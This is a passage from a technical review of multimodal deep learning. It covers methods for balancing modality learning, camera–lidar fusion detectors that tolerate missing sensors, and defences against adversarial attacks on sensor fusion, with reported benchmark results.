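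On CREMA-D, MLA raised the video branch's accuracy from 18.7% in ordinary joint training to 64.9%, and combined accuracy from 61.6% to 79.7%. With neither the classifier correction nor the certainty weights, combined accuracy was 66.3%. Adding only the correction raised it to 74.5%, and adding only the weights raised it to 72.8%. The weights are not used in training, so some of MLA's gain comes from combining predictions better.

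A much better encoder may also add little to combined accuracy. On Food-101, with encoders already pretrained on images and text, MLA raised image accuracy from 63.1% to 72.2% but combined accuracy only from 93.1% to 93.5%. The benefit may be larger when inputs are missing. On IEMOCAP, a dataset of emotional conversations with sound, images and text, Zhang and colleagues removed each input 70% of the time in both training and testing. MLA scored 55.9%, compared with 45.1% for ordinary late fusion.

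A drawback of training in turns is that an encoder is not rewarded for learning a feature that is useful only in combination with another input. In the earlier "differ" task, for instance, MLA would learn nothing from either input.

### Partly resetting the encoders

Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing and Re-learning for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, keep the shared error but periodically move each encoder part of the way back to its starting weights. To decide how far, they group each encoder's features into as many clusters as there are classes, without using the labels. The purity of the clusters is the share of examples that belong to the most common class in their cluster. The method computes purity on training data and on validation data, takes the gap g between them, and sets

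θ ← (1 − r)θ + rθ₀, with r = tanh(λg),

where θ₀ is the encoder's starting weights and λ is a setting greater than 1.

With λ = 2, an encoder with purities of 0.90 and 0.60 would move 54% of the way back to its starting weights, while one with 0.40 and 0.35 would move only 10%. The first encoder temporarily becomes less useful, which leaves more error for the second to correct. A large gap between an encoder's two purities can mean that it has learned a great deal or that it has memorised noise. The method treats both cases alike, which is reasonable because a partial reset suits either.

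Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 75.1% on CREMA-D, from 65.0% to 69.1% on Kinetics-Sounds and from 80.4% to 82.1% on UCF101. In the same tests, Wu and colleagues' algorithm for re-balancing learning speeds raised accuracy by less than a percentage point on each dataset.

### Why the leading encoder also suffers

Joint training can hurt even the dominant modality's encoder. On CREMA-D, where audio is the stronger branch, an audio encoder scores 62.2% when trained alone but 59.6% in a joint network. Suppression of the weaker modality would not explain this drop. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning*, explain it by proving that, under one assumption, fusion shrinks the gradient reaching every encoder.

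Let a_k and v_k be the audio and visual scores for class k, and let y be the correct class. Because the joint network adds the two scores, its probability for the correct class is

p = e^(a_y) / Σ_k [e^(a_k) · e^(v_k − v_y)].

An audio-only network with the same audio scores would have the same formula without the final factor. If the visual branch scores the correct class above every other class, that factor is below 1 for every wrong class, so the sum shrinks, p rises and the error 1 − p falls. In the derivation, the audio encoder's gradient is proportional to this error. Swapping the two modalities gives the same result for the visual encoder.

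Suppose there are three classes. The audio branch scores the correct class at 2, the visual branch scores it at 1, and both score the other classes at 0. Alone, the audio encoder would have an error of 0.213 and the visual encoder 0.424. When their scores are added in joint training, both receive the same error of 0.091. This reduces the audio encoder's error signal by 57% and the visual encoder's by 79%.

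Wei, Luo and Luo justify the assumption by treating the classifier's weights for each class as the centre of that class's features. Training pulls an example's features towards the correct centre and away from the others. The assumption is plausible for most training examples late in training, and in their CREMA-D network the factor was close to zero after epoch 20. It fails when the visual branch favours a wrong class, because the factor for that class then exceeds 1 and the audio encoder may get a stronger signal than it would alone, as in the earlier camera–lidar example. The proof also compares gradients at identical weights, and its gradient formula leaves out the terms from the wrong classes. It therefore explains a tendency but doesn't establish how good the finished encoders will be.

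### Separating encoder training from fusion training

Disentangled gradient learning (DGL), the method that Wei, Luo and Luo propose, gives the encoders and the fusion layers different errors. Each training step has three parts:

1. The network makes a prediction from each modality alone, by passing that encoder's features through the normal fusion layers with the other features set to zero. The resulting errors update the encoders.
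2. DGL discards the changes that these single-input errors would make to the fusion layers and classifier.
3. The network makes its usual joint prediction. The joint error updates the fusion layers and classifier but stops before it reaches the encoders.

Unlike MLA, DGL trains fusion layers on both inputs together. However, its encoders have the same limitation as MLA's, because their training doesn't reward features that are useful only in combination.

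Wei, Luo and Luo retrained several earlier methods with the same encoders. Accuracy in per cent, for each branch by itself and for the whole network, was:

| Training | CREMA-D, audio | Visual | Joint | Kinetics-Sounds, audio | Visual | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input alone | 62.2 | 68.2 | – | 48.7 | 54.6 | – |
| Ordinary joint training | 59.6 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 43.4 | 48.7 | 64.5 |
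| Gradient-Blending | 58.8 | 58.6 | 69.2 | 46.4 | 51.1 | 69.6 |
| OGM-GE | 57.8 | 40.1 | 68.8 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 66.9 |
| MLA | 60.5 | 64.2 | 73.1 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 71.1 |
| Diagnosing and Re-learning | 61.1 | 64.6 | 74.3 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 69.1 |
| DGL | 63.1 | 69.1 | 77.5 | 52.9 | 60.1 | 74.8 |

DGL was the only method whose branches all matched or beat encoders trained alone. It also raised joint accuracy from 60.1% to 75.0% in a CREMA-D network with a different kind of fusion, which links the encoders midway. On another task, labelling every pixel of indoor scenes from colour and depth images, it raised the standard overlap score from 38.6% to 41.7% when the network was trained from scratch, and from 48.5% to 50.1% with pretrained encoders.

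Both kinds of separation improved accuracy on CREMA-D. From a baseline of 65.1%, accuracy rose to 73.3% when the joint error was blocked from the encoders, to 74.2% when the single-input errors were kept out of the fusion layers, and to 77.5% with both. Part of the gain may come from tuning. The weight on the single-input errors affects only the encoders, so raising it is much like raising their learning rate, and accuracy rose from 73.4% to 77.5% as this weight went from 1 to 4.

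### Is imbalance the whole explanation?

On CREMA-D, ordinary joint training lowered the visual branch's score by 31.5 points and the audio branch's by only 2.6, which is a clear imbalance. On Kinetics-Sounds, it lowered both by about the same amount, 5.9 points for the visual branch and 5.4 for the audio branch, so imbalance is a poor description of the problem there.

A shared error that fades too early can explain the results on both datasets. It weakens both encoders, and weakens them unequally when one learns much faster than the other. Wei, Luo and Luo's proof describes the same mechanism acting in both directions, though they present it as a separate conflict between encoders and fusion.

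Closing the gap between encoders isn't enough. On Kinetics-Sounds, OGM-GE brought the two branches to 44.2% and 45.8% accuracy, mostly by making the visual branch worse, and both remained well below encoders trained alone. On CREMA-D, it raised joint accuracy by 3.7 points, but the visual branch stayed 28 points below its accuracy when trained alone.

Better encoders don't guarantee a better joint network. On CREMA-D, Gradient-Blending's visual branch was 18.5 points more accurate than OGM-GE's, but its joint network was only 0.4 points more accurate. The fusion layers also have to learn to use what the encoders supply, which may be why DGL gains from keeping the single-input errors out of those layers.

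The visual branch's 36.7% probably understates the quality of its features. Wei, Luo and Luo scored some methods' branches in their tests with denser fusion by setting the other input's features to zero. If they did the same here, the score also depends on how well the final classifier works with one input missing, which DGL trains it to do throughout. Vo and colleagues instead fitted new classifiers to the encoders' features, and found a gap of about 12.5 points between the audio and visual encoders after joint training on CREMA-D. The gap in the table is 22.9 points, but the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

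### Methods from 2026

Vo and colleagues' probe-guided gradient boosting (PGGB) strengthens the weaker encoder's gradient instead of damping the stronger one's. It uses the separate classifiers described earlier to find the weaker encoder. With two modalities, it multiplies that encoder's gradient by about 1.5, or by 1.75 when combined with OGM-GE. The formula divides each encoder's shortfall by the largest shortfall, so with two modalities the weaker encoder gets nearly the full boost unless the gap is almost exactly zero. This differs from the paper's description, in which the boost fades when the encoders are balanced.

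On CREMA-D, PGGB alone raised accuracy only from 61.6% to 62.7%, while OGM-GE reached 69.1% and the two combined reached 71.5%. The small gain from PGGB fits the earlier argument that amplifying a starved gradient restores little of it. On four datasets with less imbalance, PGGB alone had the best average of the methods tested, but its gains over joint training were all below one point.

Combining PGGB with OGM-GE can also hurt performance. On AVE, a dataset of events that are both visible and audible, the combination gained 0.7 points with pretrained encoders but lost 4.6 when training started from scratch. PGGB alone gained slightly in both cases. Vo and colleagues attribute the loss to OGM-GE's damping, because both encoders were undertrained on roughly 4,000 clips and slowing either one hurt the results.

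*BALM* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) addresses inputs that go missing at different rates during training. If sound is present in 70% of examples and text in only 30%, the text encoder has fewer examples to learn from, however informative text is. BALM first rescales each available input's features using averages across all modalities. It then measures how quickly each modality's own prediction approaches the joint prediction, and gives smaller updates to the modalities whose predictions approach it fastest. The imbalance also affects the joint prediction, so this measure has the weakness that Vo and colleagues' separate classifiers are meant to avoid.

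Nguyen and colleagues added BALM to three existing networks for recognising emotions. On IEMOCAP, with sound missing from 50% of examples, text from 70% and images from 30%, one network's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 64.0%. Another network's results ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.3 across six combinations of missing rates. Gains on a second dataset, CMU-MOSEI, were at most 1.7 points. With 90% of the text missing, BALM raised a third network's accuracy from 52.7% to 58.7%, but with 90% of the images missing, it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 65.9%. Nguyen and colleagues report this drop as a gain of 0.01 because they compare the result with the average of two networks, one of them weaker.

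Rebalancing on familiar data may not help much in new surroundings, such as a city where a car has never driven. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Multimodal Domain Generalization via Gradient Modulation and Projection*, trained networks on kitchen videos with sound from two sets of surroundings and tested them on a third:

| Training | Familiar surroundings (%) | New surroundings (%) |
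|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 74.6 | 55.0 |
| Ordinary joint training | 76.3 | 55.1 |
| OGM-GE | 77.7 | 55.7 |
| Gradient-Blending | 78.0 | 55.5 |
| Gradient modulation projection (GMP) | 78.1 | 57.4 |

With ordinary joint training, adding sound to video improved accuracy almost not at all in new surroundings. OGM-GE improved accuracy by 1.4 points in familiar surroundings but by only 0.7 in new ones. Li and colleagues argue that such methods measure a modality by how well it classifies familiar data, although a modality that does well there may transfer badly.

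Their own method, GMP, also trains a second classifier to identify which surroundings an example came from, and trains the encoders to make that classifier fail. It applies OGM-style damping separately to the two tasks. When the tasks' gradients for an encoder conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the stronger task's gradient. GMP's 2.3-point gain in new surroundings was the largest of the methods tested, but its video branch scored 52.3% there, still worse than a network trained on video alone.

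### Should the modalities learn equally?

One objection is that equal learning is the wrong goal when sensors differ in quality. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Asymmetric Reinforcing against Multi-modal Representation Bias* that methods which favour weak modalities can easily make the dominant one worse. On CREMA-D, OGM-GE lowered the dominant audio branch's score from 59.6% to 57.8%.

The case is stronger when the weak input contains little information. Wei, Li and colleagues added random noise to the audio in CREMA-D, and every earlier rebalancing method they tested then did worse than ordinary joint training. Those methods treat poor performance as undertraining, so they pushed the network to learn from noise. Diagnosing and Re-learning still improved on joint training, perhaps because it relies on each encoder's own training–validation gap instead of comparing accuracy between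 modalities. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that PGGB can't distinguish an undertrained input from an uninformative one and would amplify pure noise.

In *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, Wei, Luo and Luo base a method on this objection, Asymmetric Representation Learning (ARL). It adjusts the encoders' gradients until the network's dependence on each modality matches the inverse-variance rule. On AVE, where audio is twice as accurate as images, the ratio of audio to image dependence settled near 3. Accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 66.2% for ordinary joint training. ARL never slows an encoder, because it multiplies each gradient by a factor between 1 and 2. It also gives each encoder its own error.

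The objection applies mainly to equal reliance on the sensors, which is a different goal from equal training. A network can train every encoder as well as possible and still rely more on the better sensor in its fusion layers. The AVE results support this reply. The three balancing methods that lowered accuracy there all adjust gradients, whereas MLA raised it to 70.9% and Diagnosing and Re-learning to 69.6%.

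A useless sensor can still do harm when each encoder is trained separately. An encoder trained with its own loss can memorise noise, which makes its features look reliable on the examples used to train the fusion layers. Wang and colleagues' equal-weight control experiment on Kinetics points to this risk.

### Small datasets and clean accuracy

Most of these results come from small audio-visual classification datasets. CREMA-D, for example, has 7,442 clips, of which 744 are for testing. At 70% accuracy, the random choice of test clips alone gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a difference of two or three points between methods may be due to chance.

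Differences between papers are larger still. On CREMA-D, ordinary joint training scored 51.7% in Peng and colleagues' tests and 67.5% in Wei, Li and colleagues' tests. OGM-GE improved on it by 10.2 points in the first and 1.5 points in the second. Using one video frame per clip, Vo and colleagues got 62.5% with OGM-GE, close to its original accuracy, but their ordinary joint network already reached 60.3%. MLA scored 79.7% in its own paper, more than DGL's 77.5%. The comparison table lists 73.1% for MLA, from a run with fewer passes through the data and larger batches, so DGL's lead over MLA may depend on those settings.

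Outside classification, the tests in these papers include indoor scenes and brain scans, but none uses a camera–lidar detector. The papers mainly measure accuracy on clean or incomplete data, not under deliberate attack. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how well a rebalanced network would withstand an attack, as Gradient-Blending's UCF101 results in the CRMT tests showed.

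## Fusion designs and training aimed at failure and attack

Several camera–lidar detectors now keep a useful share of their accuracy when the lidar data disappears, but their designers haven't tested them against deliberate attacks. The most thoroughly tested defence against single-sensor attacks needs at least three inputs.

### Modality dropout

Modality dropout trains a network on some examples that are missing a whole input. *Input Dropout for Spatially Aligned Modalities* (2020) sets either the colour image or the additional input to zero with a fixed probability during training. If an input is unavailable after training, the user also sets it to zero.

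Dropout also counters starvation, because when lidar is missing from a training example, it can't remove the shared error, and the camera encoder gets about as strong a signal as it would alone. In the earlier car example, that signal was 0.5 without lidar and 0.018 with it. Dropping lidar from a fifth of such examples would raise the camera's average signal to about 0.11, roughly six times what it gets when lidar is always present.

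Dropout training can produce large gains. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) describes an event detector with eight sensors, scored by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four sensors lost, dropout training raised the score from 0.741 to 0.982, without lowering it when all eight worked. With seven lost, the score rose only from 0.543 to 0.586.

Dropout often lowers accuracy on complete data. In *AffectVerse* (2026), an emotion-recognition model trained without dropout scored 64.3% on one dataset but lost 5.1 points when inputs were missing. A dropout rate of 0.15 reduced that loss by 63% but lowered the score on complete data by 0.6 points. A rate of 0.30 reduced the loss to 0.7 points but lowered the complete-data score by 2.0. *CoLA* (2024), which covers locating the most prominent object in paired images, also found that plain dropout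 lowered accuracy when both inputs were present, while its variant, conditional dropout, avoided this.

Dropping inputs at random doesn't necessarily reduce reliance on the dominant one. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) trained a robot on camera images, language and the robot's own state. With random dropout, vision stayed dominant throughout training. The targeted version chose vision as the input to drop in 51% of steps, state in 45% and language in 5%. Vision's share of the robot's dependence fell to 0.19, below an equal share of 0.33, then rose to 0.37 after the dropout rate had declined to zero.

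### One decoder for every combination of sensors

In *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble*, Cha, Joo and colleagues (2024) trained a detector, MEFormer, to find objects using lidar, the camera or both. It builds on an earlier detector, CMT, whose decoder starts with a set of object queries. Each query is a list of numbers that represents one possible object, and the decoder updates it with information from the sensors' features.

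MEFormer runs the same decoder three times on every training example, once with both sensors' features, once with lidar's alone and once with the camera's alone. Each run predicts its own boxes and has its own error, and training minimises the sum:

L = L_both + L_lidar + L_camera.

The camera-only error stays large until the network can find the object from camera data alone, no matter how well lidar has located it. MEFormer trains the camera this way on every example, whereas dropout does so on only some.

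When both sensors work, the run that uses both can make the final prediction without extra computation. Cha and colleagues also add an optional module that lets this run's boxes use information from the single-sensor runs' boxes, with a learned adjustment for the distance between box centres.

### A camera detector with lidar as an aid

LiteFusion (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a detector that uses the camera as its primary sensor. It builds on BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, and has no separate lidar encoder. It projects the lidar points into a depth map for each camera image and into a map of the ground. Small added modules mix the depth maps into the image features at several stages, and the ground map into BEVFormer's bird's-eye view. These modules increase the number of weights by 1.1% in the base version, LiteFusion-B.

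The table gives mAP on the nuScenes validation scenes, in per cent. The results for BEVFusion, CMT and MEFormer come from Cha and colleagues, and the rest from Ren and colleagues.

| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 60.4 | 0.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| CMT's design, trained on one sensor | – | 62.4 | 40.6 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 63.6 | 42.5 |
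| BEVFormer (base version) | – | – | 41.9 |
| LiteFusion-B | 62.3 | – | 36.1 |
| LiteFusion-L (larger image encoder) | 67.8 | – | 39.2 |

BEVFusion detects almost no objects without lidar. CMT does much better, probably because it is sometimes trained with one sensor masked, as Zhao, Zheng and Li note in *SARFusion* (2026). But with either sensor missing, CMT does worse than the same design trained only on the remaining sensor. MEFormer does better than both single-sensor networks, which suggests that training with a separate error for each sensor develops the encoders more fully than masking does.

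MEFormer still loses 29 points without lidar. The camera's limits don't explain all of that loss, because StreamPETR reaches 55.0% from cameras alone.

Making the camera primary did not prevent reliance on lidar. Without lidar, LiteFusion-B scores 5.8 points lower than BEVFormer, the camera-only detector it started from, so adding lidar weakened the camera's ability to work alone. Ren and colleagues describe LiteFusion as robust because it does better without lidar than other fusion detectors do, which is a less strict standard. They report no test with the cameras missing. Since all the lidar data passes through a network built for images, losing the cameras would probably severely degrade detection, so the design may move the single point of failure to the camera.

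### Routing each object to a branch

SARFusion has a camera branch, a lidar branch and a fused branch, and a small network called a router sends each object query to one of them. In a single frame, the router can send the query for a distant pedestrian with few lidar points to the camera branch and the query for a nearby car to the lidar branch.

The router takes in a summary of the whole scene and the camera and lidar features close to the query's estimated position. The summary is computed from both sensors and trained to match written descriptions of conditions such as weather and time of day. The router uses these inputs to compute a probability for each branch and picks the branch with the highest one. During training, Zhao and colleagues degrade or remove one sensor's data and teach the router to choose the other sensor's branch.

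SARFusion reached an mAP of 71.1% with both sensors working. In artificially degraded conditions, it outscored the best competing detector in fog (69.2% to 61.4%), rain (69.7% to 66.5%), snow (64.8% to 63.5%) and strong sunlight (68.3% to 66.3%). Some of this advantage may come from training on degraded data. Zhao and colleagues don't test the router's contribution in bad weather, and in clear conditions the full design gained only 0.4 points over a single fused branch.

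When lidar failed, the router sent most queries to the camera branch, and when the camera failed, it sent most to the lidar branch. Zhao and colleagues report no accuracy for these cases, and the choice of branch alone doesn't show how many objects the detector still found.

*Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) presents ReliFusion, a detector that computes a reliability score between 0 and 1 for each sensor and multiplies the sensor's contribution by that score. With all lidar data lost, the detector's mAP fell from 70.6% to 24.6%. Without the reliability scores, it fell to 20.4%. Recognising that lidar has failed helps only a little if the camera branch can't detect objects well.

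### A missing sensor and a deceptive one

A network that works when a sensor is missing may still fail when a sensor supplies convincing false data. Training can include the exact case of a missing sensor, which gives the network no evidence, but an attacked sensor can give it strong evidence for a wrong answer.

Training with missing lidar prepares a fusion network for a lidar score of 0, but not for the negative score an attacker can cause. Suppose a detector adds its lidar and camera scores and reports a car when the total exceeds 2. After dropout training has strengthened the camera branch, lidar scores a car at 4 and the camera scores it at 3. If lidar is missing, the total is 3 and the detector still finds the car. If an attacker lowers the lidar score to −4, the total is −1 and the detector misses the car.

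The Kinetics-Sounds results followed this pattern, since altered sound did more harm than missing sound. Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik also found that dropout had mixed effects on image attacks in the lane classifiers they tested.

Training for a missing sensor may not help much when the sensor is only degraded. Cha and colleagues found that three-way decoding raised mAP over CMT by 4.2 points with lidar removed, but by only 0.1 points, from 54.9% to 55.0%, with lidar cut from 32 beams to 4. The optional module that combines boxes added another 0.9 points.

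None of the papers on MEFormer, LiteFusion, SARFusion and ReliFusion tests a deliberate attack. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that *SoK* compares, researchers had evaluated only four on systems with sensor fusion. A newer benchmark, *ATLAS* (2026), adds and removes lidar points in Waymo driving sequences, within limits based on emerging attack hardware. It covers both camera–lidar and lidar-only detectors, so researchers could use it to test whether such fusion designs also resist false lidar data.

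### Finding the input that disagrees

Yang, Lin and colleagues designed a defence for networks with three or more inputs, after finding that an attack on any one of them could defeat ordinary fusion. They keep the trained encoders frozen and add an odd-one-out network that compares the encoders' features. For three inputs, this network outputs the probability that each one has been altered and the probability that all three are clean.

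The new fusion layer contains four small networks. Three of them each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses everything. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the odd-one-out network's probabilities:

z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄.

Here e₁ is computed without the first input, and o₁ is the probability that the first input has been altered. The terms for the other two inputs work the same way. e₄ uses all three inputs, and o₄ is the probability that all are clean. If o₁ is close to 1, the first input has almost no direct influence on the answer.

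Yang, Lin and colleagues attack each input in turn and train the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers on the results. Each attack targets the complete network in its current state. For the KITTI car detector, this training updates only about 3.3% of the weights.

The attacks had the same limit of 16/256 as in the earlier KITTI tests and took ten gradient steps. Average precision for cars, in per cent, was as follows, with the earlier results in the first and last rows for comparison:

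| Fusion method | Clean | Image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features, ordinary training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Learned gate, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out defence | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Trained without the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The defence recovered most of the precision that the attacks had removed and came within about 5 points of detectors that never received the altered input. On clean data, it lowered precision by 2.9 points for cars, 1.6 for pedestrians and 2.3 for cyclists. The abstract's claim that the defence does not degrade clean performance is therefore slightly too favourable for this dataset.

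On the kitchen videos, attacks limited to 8/256 for images and motion had reduced accuracy at naming actions to zero. The defence raised accuracy under attack to between 16.8% and 22.1%, and accuracy on clean data with the defence was 31.4%. On the film reviews, accuracy under attack rose to between 66.1% and 73.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 79.8% to 82.0%.

The odd-one-out network works best when the inputs share a lot of information. It classified 94–98% of cases correctly on KITTI, where the inputs are highly redundant. On the kitchen videos, whose images, motion and sound have less in common, it classified only 67% of clean examples and 73–89% of attacked ones correctly.

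KITTI's redundancy may also make the defence look stronger than it would be on the road. The stereo depth map is computed from camera images, so a sticker on a car could alter both the depth map and the colour image. The clean lidar would then be inconsistent with both, and the defence might exclude it. The experiments don't test this, because they altered each input separately and digitally.

### Why two sensors can't settle a disagreement

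As with the two conflicting distance readings earlier, a disagreement between a camera and lidar isn't enough by itself to determine which one is wrong. An attacker could add a fake car to the lidar data on an empty road, or hide a real car from the camera on another road. In both cases, lidar detects a car and the camera doesn't. If the attacks are good enough to make the sensor data from the two roads identical, any fixed rule will give the same answer for both roads and be wrong about one of them.

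A detector can look for other traces of an attack, such as a car that suddenly appears from one frame to the next, but an attacker can try to avoid leaving them. Without such traces, the designer still has to choose between making it easier for attackers to hide real objects and making it easier for them to fake objects.

A third sensor helps only if the same attack can't easily affect it and its data is good enough to settle a disagreement between the other two. Radar is less exposed than a second camera to attacks on an object's appearance. But in the tested camera–radar detectors, radar mainly confirms or adjusts objects the camera has already proposed, so those networks couldn't use it as independent evidence.

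### Attacking the reliability estimate

Weighting sensors at run time gives an attacker a second target. Suppose a detector reports a car when its weighted score is above zero. The clean camera scores the car at 3, and an attack has lowered lidar's score to −1:

| Weight on lidar | Weight on camera | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

When lidar data has been altered, giving it less weight makes detection more secure than weighting the sensors equally. But if the attacker can also make the altered data look reliable, the detector misses a car that equal weights would have found.

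The reliability estimates in these detectors are vulnerable to this kind of attack. ReliFusion computes each sensor's score from that sensor's own features, so an attacker who alters the data also alters the evidence used to score it. SARFusion's scene summary uses both sensors, so false lidar data could affect how the router rates the camera. Because SARFusion picks a single branch, a wrong choice can exclude the clean sensor entirely. Cao and colleagues' reliability map is similarly vulnerable because it depends partly on the density of lidar points.

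Both detectors also learn to judge how reliable each sensor is from examples of degraded data. Fog and lost beams leave obvious signs, but an attacker can look for a change that fools the detector without leaving those signs. The learned gate in the KITTI comparison trained on deliberate attacks and still lost 32 to 48 points when an attacker targeted it.

Confidence weights may also protect against errors from only one sensor. In the camera–radar networks, they limit the harm from false radar points but not from camera errors. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating the reliability of every sensor, checking that the sensors agree, and having a way to keep operating when one is badly degraded.

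### Training the more fragile modality

Vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VARMAT) is meant to make the network itself less sensitive. It builds on the vulnerability measure that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use in their attacks, which multiplies the size of a modality's features by the size of the loss gradient with respect to those features. VARMAT adds the penalty β Σ ‖gₘ‖ to ordinary adversarial training, where gₘ is that gradient for modality m and β sets the strength of the penalty. Modalities with steep gradients contribute most to the penalty, so training focuses on reducing those gradients.

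The penalty leaves out the size of the features because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking them towards zero. Rescaling can still lower it, however. If the features grow tenfold and the next layer's weights shrink tenfold, the gradient falls tenfold while the predictions stay the same. An attack limited to a percentage of the features' size would do as much damage as before. The improved test results suggest that the networks did more than rescale their features.

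Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used CMU-MOSEI (sentiment) and UR-FUNNY (humour), which both combine video, text and sound, and AVMNIST, which combines images and sound. They trained the networks with attacks of strength 0.01. The table gives results at strength 0.5, an attack budget equal to half the features' size, shared among the modalities. Robust accuracy counts only examples that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack. The adversarial training method in the table is FGSM-EP, which computes each attack in a single gradient step and reuses information from earlier epochs.

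| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD focused on fragile modalities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | Ordinary | 77.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Adversarial | 79.1 | 63.8 | 58.9 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Adversarial + VARMAT | 78.1 | 68.6 | 65.0 |
| UR-FUNNY | Ordinary | 64.6 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| UR-FUNNY | Adversarial | 64.3 | 49.4 | 47.7 |
| UR-FUNNY | Adversarial + VARMAT | 62.8 | 57.2 | 54.5 |
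| AVMNIST | Ordinary | 69.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| AVMNIST | Adversarial | 67.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| AVMNIST | Adversarial + VARMAT | 62.2 | 11.1 | 8.5 |

Here VARMAT reduced clean accuracy by 1.0 to 5.6 points. Adding it to three other fast adversarial training methods also improved robustness on every dataset, by as much as 22.2 points on UR-FUNNY, and sometimes raised clean accuracy slightly.

On CMU-MOSEI, penalising only the most fragile modality gave lower robust accuracy (62.6–66.8%) than penalising all three (65.6–68.6%).

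The main tests altered features that the encoders had already computed, so they show little about how easily a change to the raw input fools an encoder. None of the datasets involves driving. VARMAT could in principle help a two-sensor detector, because it doesn't need to identify which input is false, but it would have to make the camera and lidar encoders less sensitive, not only the layers after them.

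### Attackers who know the defence

Wang, Fu and colleagues note that attackers have broken most defences that lack a mathematical guarantee by using stronger attacks adapted to those defences. They name adversarial training as an exception.

The odd-one-out defence has passed a test of this kind. Yang, Lin and colleagues computed their attacks with full knowledge of the defended network, including the part that detects altered inputs. However, the attacks used ten gradient steps, which is fairly modest, and a longer search might do more damage.

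VARMAT's defence lies entirely in the network's weights, so an attack that follows the trained network's gradients accounts for that defence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried an attack that exploits differences in fragility. In the tests of CRMT and of Park and colleagues' retrained versions of AVOD, the attacks also targeted the defended networks.

Even a test like this can mislead if it covers only one kind of attack. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues penalised feature size as well as gradients, robust accuracy against feature attacks on CMU-MOSEI rose to 73–76%, close to clean accuracy. Against attacks on the inputs, it fell to 3–30%, compared with 10–54% for VARMAT.

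MMCert, the method of Wang, Fu and colleagues, provides a guarantee against any attacker who alters up to a set number of elements in each input, even one who knows the defence. It repeatedly draws a small random sample of pixels from each input, makes a prediction from every sample and takes a vote. If the attacker has altered only a few pixels, most samples contain none of them.

Let q be the probability that a sample avoids every altered pixel. Apart from small corrections, the attack can't change the predicted class if that class's share of votes exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2(1 − q). Suppose a colour image and a depth image each have 10,000 pixels, the method samples 100 from each, and an attacker alters 10 in each. Then q is about 0.82 and the required lead is 0.36, so a class that wins 75% to 25% would still win after the attack.

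Wang, Fu and colleagues tested MMCert on road segmentation and emotion recognition, where it gave stronger guarantees than a method extended from single-input networks. Large patches are much harder to guard against. If a patch covers 1% of the colour image in this example, q falls to 0.37 and the required lead exceeds 100%, so no vote can be guaranteed. Sampling only 10 pixels from each image would reduce the required lead to 19%, but the network would then have to make each prediction from those pixels alone.
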